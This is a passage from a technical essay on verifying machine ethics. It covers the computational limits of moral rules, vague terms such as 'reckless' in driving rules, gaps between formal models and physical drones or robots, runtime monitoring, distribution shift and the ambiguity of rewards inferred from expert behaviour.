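Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe a situation, and a robot has to recognise considerate behaviour with an error rate of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence. If it considers only rules that require some features to be present and others absent, about 500 examples are enough. If it considers every possible rule, the formula gives 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million possible situations. The robot can learn from a few hundred examples only because its designer has assumed what form a moral rule takes. Stenseke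 sees justifying such assumptions, more than the computation, as the real problem in moral machine learning.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best that limited resources allow.

### How much the hardness results prove

That conclusion is sound, but "perfect" is a very demanding standard. The argument about plans assumes that any combination of actions can have any value. For 30 actions, a designer would have to specify over a billion values, which nobody could do. If she scores each action and each pair of actions instead, she needs only 465 numbers. Finding the best combination is still NP-hard in general, but with 30 actions a computer can try every combination. Stenseke accepts that small problems and problems with a helpful structure can be manageable. The paper also warns that such an analysis reveals little about a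 self-driving car unless it starts from what that particular car can do.

The undecidable problems are also less of a threat to verification than they seem. The result about stit logic is about whether a formula is true in any possible model. Model checking is easier because it checks the formula in one given finite model, and the algorithm for Dominance Act Utilitarianism always finishes. For decisions with no last step, the undecidable problem is finding the exact optimum. If each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, as in the hospital drone example, everything after the hundredth step makes up less than 0.003 percent of the highest possible total, so an algorithm can stop there with almost no loss.

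Most of these results therefore describe a problem of scale. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions, and the number of states in a model grows similarly with the number of agents. Unlimited computing power would remove both obstacles.

Until then, settling for a good enough plan is a moral decision. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. An engineer planning parcel deliveries might accept that. If the numbers are lives, somebody has to justify the difference, and a theorem about the quality of the approximation is not a justification.

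### What counts as reckless

Vagueness is harder to dismiss. It was the reason why Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised only four of the six Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules. The rule "Do not cut-in recklessly" did get a formula:

$$\odot[\alpha\ cstit: \Box(\psi \lor \psi_r \rightarrow \neg\psi_r)]$$

Here ψ stands for a cut-in that isn't reckless and ψᵣ for a reckless one. The formula means that the car ought to ensure that whenever it cuts in, it doesn't do so recklessly. This is logically equivalent to a duty never to cut in recklessly, and neither version defines "reckless". Before a computer can check the duty, somebody has to decide which manoeuvres in the model count as reckless.

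An engineer could define "reckless" by the distance between cars. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake equally hard. If one cuts in ahead of the other and then brakes, the driver behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance she travels before reacting. That is 30 metres if she reacts in one second and 60 metres if she takes two. Either number makes the rule precise, but the first would make a gap of 29.9 metres reckless and one of 30.1 metres acceptable, and no driver uses the word that way.

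Proving the strictest version would also prove the weaker ones, since a car that always leaves 60 metres always leaves 30. But that car could never change lanes where cars follow one another 40 metres apart. The sixth RSS rule is meant to prevent such driving, which Mobileye's proposal describes as over-cautious and likely to block traffic. The threshold therefore has to balance the risk to one driver against the delay to others, and measuring reaction times more precisely won't determine how much delay is justified to avoid a given risk.

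Philosophers call words like "generous", "selfish" and "reckless" thick concepts, because they describe behaviour and evaluate it at the same time. A distance can replace the descriptive part of "reckless", but it doesn't settle whether driving that close deserves blame. Stenseke notes that legislators often leave laws vague on purpose, so that courts can work out their meaning as new situations arise. A car in traffic has to apply "reckless" within a fraction of a second, before any court could consider the case.

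### Different communities and more exceptions

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call the line between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. A manufacturer can store a different minimum gap for each country, which helps when the car crosses a border but not when two drivers on the same street disagree. A theorem prover could work out which duties follow from both drivers' standards and where the standards conflict, but not which should prevail, because neither driver's standards settle that question.

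Stenseke sketches a sceptical argument that there can be no decidable moral language as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean. This confuses decidability with agreement. Once somebody fixes a definition, a computer may well be able to decide every case, even if people still disagree about which definition to give it.

Exceptions add a different burden, because each new yes-or-no condition can double the number of situations to judge. The rule about opening a patient's curtains depends on whether she is dressed and whether she is highly distressed. It could also depend on whether a neighbour is looking in, another patient is asleep or there is smoke in the room. Twenty conditions give over a million situations, and a panel that judged one a minute would need almost nine years of full-time work. In practice, panels write a general rule, add the exceptions they think of and assume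 that the other combinations are harmless. The wrongly nested exceptions in the care robot's mealtime rule showed the risk of this approach.

The best reply is to limit the domain. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. In their two test cases, it helps the user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help after a fall or in a fire. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users would start with broad principles and choose a practical stand-in for each. For autonomy, they might choose the user's assent, which the robot can detect with speech recognition. This leads to the rule that delays an emergency call if a user on the floor doesn't assent to it.

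A group can discuss a few dozen rules like this one thoroughly, and software can search them for conflicts and gaps, but the search for gaps covers only the harms that somebody has listed. The stand-in can also fail when a user who is confused after a fall refuses help that she would normally want, because the robot would then obey its rule without meaningfully respecting her autonomy.

Calinescu and colleagues regard stopping development at this stage as a valid and necessary outcome if the group can't find a stable combination of rules and capabilities. This is a good answer for a kitchen robot, whose makers can decide which jobs it does, but it helps much less with a car on public roads, which has to deal with whatever happens there.

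### Degrees instead of sharp lines

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, handle vagueness with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. In their version of the curtain rule, the user scores her clothes by how dressed they make her. For example, a dress scores 1, trousers 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1, and extra pairs of socks add nothing. She counts as dressed when the total reaches 0.8, so trousers and a T-shirt are enough, at 0.9.

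The printed algorithm gets this case wrong, however. Its loop runs once per garment, but it needs two rounds to finish one garment and move to the next. It therefore stops before it counts the T-shirt and reports that the user is undressed. If she puts on socks, the loop runs a third time, and the algorithm counts the T-shirt and reports that she is dressed. A programmer could easily fix this, but it shows how turning a sensible definition into code can introduce errors.

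For "highly distressed", the robot uses the patient's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each reading belongs to some degree to one or more of three levels, such as low, medium and high. There are 81 combinations of levels, and a rule assigns each one a distress value of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The final score is a weighted average:

$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here Dᵢ is the distress value in rule i, and wᵢ measures how well the readings fit that rule. In the worked example, the score is 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the patient is undressed.

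With a score of 0.59, the robot would have left them closed. The sharp cutoff now applies to the final score instead of the individual readings. This is an improvement, because a slightly faster pulse now changes the score slightly instead of moving the patient into another category. But someone has to justify the 0.6, which Assadi and Inverardi derive from a single illustrative case, and decide that distress should override privacy. That second decision was already part of the original rule, before any fuzzy logic was added.

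*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) uses degrees for compliance itself. It gives each norm a number, which is negative when the system violates the norm, and a weight for the norm's importance. The weighted sum is the system's "conscience score". This score can be positive even when the system violates a norm. Suppose a drone stays 50 metres clear of a playground, which counts as +50, but exceeds a noise limit by 5 decibels, which counts as −5. If both weights are 1, it scores +45. A second measure avoids this problem by adding up only the violations, which gives 5 here.

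A filter then changes the drone's planned action as little as possible while reducing the violations. It minimises the square of the change plus η times the total violation, where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the planned route runs 10 metres inside the playground's boundary, and the playground norm has a weight of 1. Moving the route outwards by s metres then costs

$$s^2 + \eta(10 - s).$$

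With η = 10, the filter's optimal correction is 5 metres, which leaves the drone over the playground. The filter moves the drone all the way out only when η is at least 20. Whether the drone complies therefore depends on the designer's choice of η.

Batzorig and colleagues call their framework a "quantitative companion" to deontic logic. It is useful for measuring how badly a system breaks a rule, which a true-or-false result can't show. But its weights must set how many metres of playground are worth one decibel of noise. This brings back a problem that deontic logic was partly meant to avoid, which is that numerical weights are hard to interpret.

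### Drawing the line in the open

A self-driving car has a threshold between acceptable and reckless driving whether or not anybody writes it down. If a car with a learned driving policy cuts in when there are 25 metres behind it but not when there are 20, its threshold is somewhere between the two, encoded in millions of parameters, where a regulator can't easily find it or object to it. If the specification requires 30 metres, the regulator can compare that figure with crash records and demand a different one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take a similarly practical view, accepting that every formalisation can be refined and aiming for a useful one rather than the most detailed.

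This is a strong argument for writing rules down, although it doesn't show that any particular rule is right. A precise rule also makes it easier to follow the wording while ignoring the purpose. A car that always leaves 30.1 metres would pass the check even on a wet road, where a considerate driver would leave far more.

Unlimited computing power would help people choose the number. An engineer could simulate every gap from 10 to 60 metres in every kind of weather and report how many crashes and blocked lane changes each would cause. She could also run all million combinations of conditions for the curtain rule and pick out those where the robot does something odd. But people would still have to judge which of those results are wrong, and how many blocked lane changes are worth one avoided crash. Drivers who accept different levels of risk could want different gaps even after studying the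 same perfect simulation.

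## Does a proof about a model hold for the physical system?

Every model of a physical system leaves things out. This makes the model easier to check, but a proof about it may then fail for the machine. According to *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), the machine has a property if the model has it and the assumptions that connect the model to the machine are true. The study collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems and labeled each by subject. More than half of the labels concern the model itself, such as its choice of states or its accuracy. Only 8.5 percent concern sensing and perception, although a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can break its obligations however good its planner is.

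### What a model leaves out

The barrier function for a drone flying straight at the playground shows how a correct proof can fail to hold for a real drone. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops exactly at the boundary if it starts 10 metres away. But the calculation assumes that the drone brakes immediately and at full strength, and that it has the correct location of the boundary.

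| Left out of the model | Example | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator delay | The motors take 0.2 seconds to respond | 2 m |
| Perception error | The camera places the boundary 3 metres too far away | 3 m |
| Other people's behaviour | Children are playing 5 metres outside the boundary | 5 m |
| Rare conditions | Ice reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared | 2.5 m |

The first row is a common problem. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), most simulators model motors as delivering the commanded force instantly, but real motors lag. An engineer who knows all four figures can make the drone brake 12.5 metres earlier. The main danger is a problem that isn't in the table because she hasn't thought of it.

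In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained tiny neural networks to fly a quadrotor in simulation. They kept only policies that passed a statistical check, which established with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the simulated scenarios would end in a violation or in poor performance. Some policies used only the network, while others used it to correct a conventional linear controller. The combined policies did better in simulation, and also in a more detailed simulator with the manufacturer's model of the drone. On the real drone, the network-only policy completed its course, but the combined policy crashed at both 50 and 100 commands per second.

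Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which depended on an inaccurate model of the drone. They had added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors, but noise that averages out to zero doesn't prepare a policy for an error that is always in the same direction. The crashes don't strictly refute the 1 percent figure, because the researchers chose difficult test flights instead of drawing them at random from the verified scenarios. But the crashes show that passing such a check is weak evidence about a machine that differs from its simulator.

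### How a small error grows

Suppose the model is nearly right at every step. In each state, its probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε in total variation, which means that no set of next states has a probability that differs by more than ε between the model and the machine. The drone follows the same policy in both. The following argument limits how far off the probability of a violation within H steps can be:

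1. Imagine the model and the machine running side by side from the same state. Their probabilities overlap except for a share of at most ε, so a mathematician can pair their random outcomes in such a way that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. They therefore stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ.
3. While they stay together, either both have violated the obligation or neither has.
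4. The two probabilities of a violation can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the runs have separated:

$$|P_{model} - P_{machine}| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon.$$

For ε = 0.001 and ten steps a second, the bounds grow like this:

| Steps H | Time | 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ | Hε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 0.632 | 1 |
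| 18,000 | 30 minutes | almost 1 | 18 |

After 1,000 steps, Hε reaches 1. Any two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the simple bound is useless, and the sharper one is hardly better.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the sharper bound for a broad class of models and shows that no general bound can improve on it. The proof uses a case like a drone that hovers beside the playground. In the model, the drone never drifts over the boundary, but in reality a gust carries it across with probability 0.001 at each step, so the real risk reaches 63 percent after 1,000 steps. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) extends this kind of bound to PCTL, the logic that the Oregon checker uses. Its example compares a padlock that nobody can open with a real one that a thief might open by luck. Over 1,000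 attempts, the probabilities of the two locks being opened differ by 0.01, and the theorem gives a bound of 0.0101.

The problem is worse for obligations with no time limit. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) notes that models can be very close at each step yet differ strongly even in the probability of ever reaching some state.

But the true error is often far below the bound. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) points out that such bounds add the maximum error at every step, even for runs whose outcome is already settled. The hospital drone on the long route needs two attempts on average. If each attempt crosses the playground with probability 0.011 instead of 0.01, and reaches the hospital slightly less often, the total risk rises from 0.02 to 0.022 and stays there as H grows. The argument above still works if we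 replace H with the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled.

This favours planner-level models, which take a few long steps instead of thousands of short ones. However, ε then has to cover everything that can go wrong during a whole leg of the flight, so an engineer has to measure it over whole legs. With short steps, ε would have to be too small to confirm in practice. The drone's risk is 0.02 and its limit is 0.05, which leaves 0.03 for errors in the model. Spread over the 18,000 steps of a half-hour flight, that is at most 0.0000017 per step. By Hoeffding's bound, confirming a single probability that precisely would take over 600 billion observations.

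### Abstractions that err on the safe side

A check of a prohibition on a cautious abstraction can give false alarms but cannot miss a violation. A modeller can show that an abstraction is cautious with a simulation relation, which pairs each state of the machine with a state of the model. Paired states must agree on everything that appears in the formula, and whenever the machine can move, the model must be able to move to a state paired with the machine's new one. Every run of the machine then has a matching run in the model. Braking 12.5 metres earlier makes the model cautious in this sense, provided that the four figures really are upper limits, but the drone can then no longer use a corridor 10 metres from the playground.

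To approximate probabilities, Bian and Abate divide a continuous state space into cells. Each basic property mentioned in the formula must be either true throughout a cell or false throughout it, and the probabilities of moving from any two points in a cell into any given set of cells may differ by at most ε. One point can then represent the whole cell, and the bound above applies. In a weather model with continuous humidity, an abstraction with 2,000 states gave a probability of 0.3654 for two rainy days in a row within three days, compared with the exact value of 0.3658.

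That model has only one continuous variable. If the dynamics are smooth, the permitted cell width is proportional to ε, which must shrink as the horizon grows. Doubling the flight's length therefore means halving the cell width, and with a quadrotor's twelve variables that produces too many cells to compute.

A model that groups states together can be wrong even when each state in a group resembles its neighbour. Bian and Abate build a chain of states in which each behaves almost like the next, but the first always leads to the goal and the last never does. A weaker definition of closeness from the literature treats the whole chain as one group, so the model's probability of reaching the goal can be off by 1 after two steps, however small ε is.

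A mathematician can prove a simulation relation between two models but not between a model and a physical car, because any equations describing the car are themselves a model. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses this gap with measurements. The researchers proved that an abstract controller is safe and reaches its waypoints, then monitored whether Autoware, a real driving program, behaves as the abstract controller allows. On stretches where it does, the proof should also apply to the program. Two accuracy parameters set how closely the program has to match, and loosening them lets more stretches qualify but weakens the guarantee. The experiments used simulated vehicles, so they did not test whether the guarantee holds for a physical car.

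### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability. To learn one from a log, a program counts how often each action led to each next state and computes a confidence interval for each probability. It divides the permitted chance of error among the intervals so that, with, say, 95 percent confidence, every interval contains the true probability. The checker then assumes the least favourable probabilities within the ranges.

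Suppose the log contains 1,000 attempts at the long route, of which 490 reached the hospital, 500 turned back and 10 crossed the playground. The interval for a crossing is then about 0.004 to 0.020, and arrivals could be as rare as 0.45. In the worst case the drone crosses with probability 0.020 and turns back with probability 0.53, so its total risk is

$$\frac{0.020}{1 - 0.53} \approx 0.043.$$

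The drone passes the check against its limit of 0.05. With 100 attempts in the same proportions, the worst case is about 0.15, and the compliant drone fails the check because the log is too short.

With many states, the ranges can become useless. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) reduces this problem by using what engineers know about the causes of uncertainty. In its example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels. The rover's chance of getting a message through depends on its position in a known way and on the two channels' unknown reliabilities. Data from one position therefore narrow the ranges at all the others. For the drone, the shared unknown could be wind strength.

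They drew 100,000 runs from each test model, learned ranges at 99.9 percent confidence, and calculated the lowest and highest probability that a given policy satisfies its formula:

| Problem | States | Separate intervals | With known structure | Time with structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 15 minutes |
| Mars rover | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 | 2 minutes |
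| Mars rover, largest | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 | 38 minutes |

The largest of these models has 35 times as many states as the cart-pole model. The data came from models that had exactly the assumed structure, but a real rover might differ, for example by having a third source of failure. If no values of the unknown quantities fit all the intervals, the method returns an empty set, which is evidence that the assumed structure is wrong.

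Schnitzer and colleagues also compute robust policies, which maximize worst-case performance over all the models in the range. If the true model is in the range, the policy performs at least as well as its guarantee. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) provides such a guarantee after any number of observations, so an engineer can stop collecting data whenever the result is good enough. A robust policy may earn less reward because it guards against conditions that never occur.

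Ranges that include zero cause another difficulty. If the log contains no crossing from some state, the range might be 0 to 0.003, and we can't tell from the data whether a crossing is possible there. This matters little when calculating the probability of reaching a state. But according to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), checking richer temporal formulas with such ranges is like solving a game and needs a special kind of automaton. Engineers often avoid this by deciding in advance which transitions are possible, which adds another assumption about the machine.

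### Watching the assumptions in service

A monitor can compare the machine with its model during operation and raise an alarm when they no longer match. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) treats this as betting against the model. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each step, it bets all its money on what will happen next, at odds that give it no expected profit under any probabilities in the model's ranges. It raises the alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If the model is right, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 percent, however long the machine runs.

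In the paper's example, a robot moves along a line, and in the model a step to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. An unmodelled wind raises the real probability to 0.95. One permitted bet multiplies the money by 1.1 if the robot goes right and by 0.4 if it goes left. If the model is correct, the expected multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet loses money on average. In the wind, the money reaches 20 units after about 67 steps.

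That bet relied on knowing the wind, which a real monitor has to discover. On a line of 13 cells, with a robot that usually tries to go left, a monitor that learned about each transition separately took about 2,100 steps. One that used the robot's coordinates, and so could learn that the wind is the same everywhere, took about 350. Kurečka and colleagues also ran 925 tests in 23 environments, where their method generally detected mismatches sooner than earlier methods did.

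Detecting the error in 67 steps may still be too slow. The wind puts the probability 0.1 outside the model's range, and with an error of that size, Hε reaches 1 after ten steps. Detection lags further behind for smaller errors, because the time to detect an error grows roughly with 1/ε², while harm can occur in a time as short as 1/ε. For an error of 0.001 beyond the same range, the best possible bet would need about 760,000 steps, or about 42 half-hour flights. A fleet of drones could complete those in a day, but the first drone might cross the playground long before then. Such monitors are therefore more useful for withdrawing a certificate than for preventing the first violation.

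A monitor also has to tolerate harmless differences between the model and the system. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a plan to apply a shield only while a simulated car behaved as the model's equations predicted. The simulator and the equations disagreed so often that this would have switched the shield off in most situations. The paper therefore used a looser test, which checked only whether the car was still in a state that the proof covers.

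A monitor can compare only what it observes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor's validity depends on how accurately the system turns physical states into symbols such as "playground ahead". If the drone's camera mistakes a playground for a car park, a monitor that relies on the same camera will not detect the error.

Hybrid monitors, which combine a formal model with learned probabilities, can allow for imperfect sensors. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn a model in which the true state is hidden and probabilities are given as ranges. The monitor computes the highest risk of a violation that is compatible with those ranges and the noisy observations it receives. In a test with two robots and 1,001 states, a monitor that used single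 probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, though mostly by a little, while the monitor that used ranges almost always overestimated it.

Scale is a problem for the monitor too. With a model of 2,161 states, it took 20 milliseconds per estimate, which is fast enough for many robots. In a simulation of an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic, its risk estimates were far off with 10,760 states, and with 21,520 states the experiment didn't finish within twelve hours. A project described by CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, aims to improve on this by 2028, partly by combining formal models with learned ones.

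### When service conditions differ from the test

An engineer who relies on sampled flights assumes that later flights will come from the same distribution. A change in that distribution is called distribution shift. In the earlier example, the drone crossed the playground only in strong wind. One test flight in ten was windy, and the measured risk was 2 percent. If three flights in ten are windy in service, the risk triples to 6 percent, and the drone exceeds its limit even though neither the drone nor the statistics contain an error. Using a simulator doesn't remove the problem, because the conclusions still depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are, as *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes.

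She can correct for a shift that she can measure. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights each calibration run by how common its conditions are in service relative to the tests. Here each windy flight counts three times and each calm one 0.78 times, which gives the correct 6 percent. Estimating the weights requires some data from service. The method also assumes that the drone behaves the same in any given wind as it did in the tests, and that the test flights included every condition that matters, because weighting cannot correct for a condition, such as snow, that was never tested.

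If she can't measure the shift, she can assume a limit on its size. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) and *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) both use versions of conformal prediction that remain valid within such a limit, but they require wider safety margins. In the simplest case, the limit is on total variation distance. If the shift is at most 0.05, it can raise the chance of exceeding the margin by at most 0.05, so she sets a margin that holds 95 percent of the time before the shift so that it holds at least 90 percent of the time after it.

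In the earlier example with 19 calibration flights, the 90 percent guarantee was that the next flight would stay at least 31 metres from the playground. Aiming for 95 percent means using the worst of the 19 flights, which strayed over the playground, so the guarantee no longer rules out a crossing. If the shift could be as large as 0.1, no number of calibration flights would restore the 90 percent guarantee, and the calibration data can't show how large the shift will be.

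### Evidence for a particular obligation

A model is good enough for checking a rule if its remaining errors could not change the verdict. A model used to check a rule about playgrounds, for example, may be badly wrong about battery temperature. For the rule that the drone crosses with probability at most 0.05, good evidence would have two parts. First, the model's worst-case crossing probability would be below 0.05 across parameter ranges learned from real flights. Second, on new flights in service conditions, the drone would cross about as often as the model predicts. Instruments other than the drone's own camera should record the crossings. If a monitor raises no alarm during those flights, that adds evidence only if the flights were long enough for it to detect an error that could change the verdict.

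An absolute prohibition needs a different kind of evidence, because no number of flights without a violation can prove that one will never happen. The engineer has to measure the longest motor delay and the largest camera error, build them into a conservative model, and then try hard to exceed those limits by testing with ice, low sun and worn motors. A single recorded movement that the model doesn't allow invalidates the proof for the physical system.

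To show that the drone ought to avoid the playground, the model must also be right about the route the drone doesn't take. With a penalty of 10 for a crossing, the long route has the higher expected reward only if the short one crosses the playground on more than about 10 percent of flights. The model's figure is 20 percent, but a drone that always takes the long route produces no data to check it. If that figure is right, about 70 flights on the short route would usually be enough to show that the rate is above 10 percent, and around 14 of them would cross the playground. The engineer would have to make those flights when the playground is empty, and then justify assuming that the wind is the same at lunchtime.

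## Can data show what a system ought to do?

In Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), the drone's duty depends on how often the short route takes it over the playground and on the penalty for each crossing. About 70 test flights can show how often it crosses, but no number of flights can show that a crossing deserves a penalty of 10. The worth of a result has to come from another source, such as a designer's judgement or the behaviour of people who already do the job well.

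### How a small error replaces a duty

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate EAU with a small example whose outcomes are labeled only with letters. Suppose B means that a care robot helps its own patient, and A means that it helps the patient next door instead. The robot can stay in the room or go to the door. From the door, it can go next door or turn back.

| Option | Value of the outcome | Average | Guarantees |
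|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 or 5, equally likely | 7.5 | B |
| Go to the door, then next door | 7 | 7.0 | A |
| Go to the door, then turn back | 8 (70 percent) or 4 (30 percent) | 6.8 | B |

Staying is best, so the robot ought to help its own patient. Suppose an engineer estimates the value of staying from 50 recorded outcomes, and only 19 of them are good. Her estimate is 6.9, so going next door looks best. The checker then reports that the robot has a strategic duty to help the other patient, which is incompatible with its real duty. A sample with 19 or fewer good outcomes turns up about 6 percent of the time.

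The same error would leave the robot with neither duty under the original one-step "ought", because the robot might still turn back at the door. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show this difference by raising the value of the sure outcome from 7 to 10.

The engineer can work out how many outcomes she needs. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and Δ is the error she can tolerate, 95 percent confidence takes about

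$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 2.5}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

samples, provided that she already knows the 7.0. If she had to estimate both values from equally noisy data, she would need about 192 samples of each. The cart-pole model averaged only five recorded moments for each action. With five samples of staying, the estimate would fall below 7 about 19 percent of the time and equal it 31 percent of the time. An exact tie makes both options optimal, and since they guarantee different things, the robot would have neither duty.

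With outcomes this variable, a gap of 0.05 takes about 9,600 samples to detect, and a gap of 0.01 takes about 240,000. The example has another near-tie, which matters if the robot is already at the door. Going next door is worth 7.0 and turning back is worth 6.8, and telling them apart takes about 320 samples of turning back. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas remark that one may in practice assume some difference ε between utilities, but an engineer working from data has to show that her errors are smaller than ε.

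Choosing the wrong option in a near-tie loses at most 0.5 in value on average, but it reverses the duty, so a hospital that asks which patient the robot has to help gets the opposite answer.

A better approach is for the checker to keep every option that could still be the best, given the data, and to report a duty only if all of those options guarantee it. With five samples, it would then return "undecided" for the care robot. But if two flight paths both avoid the playground, the drone ought to avoid it, however close the paths' values are. The engineer needs large samples only where nearly equal options differ in what they guarantee.

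As with the drone's short route, she also needs samples of options that the robot doesn't normally take.

### Inferring values from behaviour

So far, somebody has supplied the 10 and the 5. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for estimating such numbers from an expert's behaviour. A typical algorithm starts with an initial reward, computes the behaviour it would produce, compares that with the expert's, and adjusts the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because several rewards can lead to the same optimal policy.

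Suppose an experienced pilot always sends the hospital drone by the long route. If a delivery earns 10 points, the long route is the best policy for any playground penalty above about 4, so the pilot's log is as consistent with a penalty of 10 as with one of 100. Now suppose the wind drops and the short route crosses the playground on only 5 percent of flights. The long route is then best only for penalties above about 28. The drone ought to keep its risk below 3 percent if the penalty is 100, but has no such duty if it is 10. The pilot's log can't be used to determine which penalty is right.

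Experts who sometimes make mistakes reveal more, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how bad they consider it. A common model assumes that they choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Even then, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, explains, the reward r produces the same behaviour as

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

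where s′ is the next state, β is the discount factor and Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Whatever Φ adds at one step is cancelled at the next, apart from an amount that depends on the starting state, which the expert can't change.

For example, let β be 0.9, and let Φ be −20 at the playground and 0 elsewhere. A penalty of 10 for entering the playground then becomes a bonus of 8 for entering and a penalty of 20 for leaving one step later. The later penalty is worth 18 after discounting, so the total is still −10. In the original model, the drone has exactly the same duties under both rewards. But suppose an engineer later lets the drone end its flight by landing on the playground, with no reward of its own for landing. This is a loss of 10 under the original reward and a gain of 8 under the equivalent one.

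*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result and adds that the reward is arbitrary in situations the expert never encounters. This complicates verification, because duties that arise after a breach apply in situations that a good expert avoids.

Researchers reduce the ambiguity by adding judgements that the log doesn't contain. Economists fix the value of one action in every state, which Kang shows is enough to determine all the other rewards. In a classic study of bus maintenance, for instance, the modeller supplies the cost of replacing the engine. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) deals with imperfect experts, for whom a reward that is the same everywhere still fits the data. It selects a reward that separates the experts as far as possible from a policy known or assumed to be much worse.

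*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much the remaining ambiguity matters. If the exponential model is right and the environment stays the same, the learned reward ranks every policy correctly, so the duties derived from it are also correct. If the expert instead behaves perfectly, the learned reward identifies the best policies but may rank the others wrongly in all but the most trivial environments. That is a problem for a designer who wants the best policy among those that satisfy a separate rule, because the rule may exclude the expert's policy.

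Even a slight change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor removes the guarantee, and the learned reward can then be as wrong as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. Misjudging how the expert discounts the future has a similar effect, which is worrying because people don't discount the way the standard models assume. These worst-case theorems show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, not that an algorithm will usually choose one. Skalse and Abate recommend using the method cautiously and evaluating the learned rewards carefully.

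### When the expert may be irrational

The ambiguity is much worse if nobody knows how rational the expert is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour. Take a driver who speeds to work every day. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- She wants to arrive early and acts accordingly.
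- She wants nothing at all and speeds out of habit.
- She hates arriving early but always picks the worst action for her own aims.

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. More observation can't identify the right reward, because this holds even when we know what the person would do in every state. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify it either. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the description, and an explanation in which the person wants nothing is probably shorter than a realistic account of human biases.

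Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra assumptions. They conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what mistakes they make. In practice, people share many of these assumptions. Nobody believes that the driver hates arriving early, for example, and people often agree about when someone is being irrational. An engineer can build these shared assumptions into the algorithm, but she should state them, because the data can't test them.

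### Learning obligations directly

Some researchers learn norms directly instead of learning a reward. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use a very conservative rule. If all demonstrators take the same action in a state, that action is obligatory there. If they take different actions, each of those is permitted. Any action nobody takes there is forbidden.

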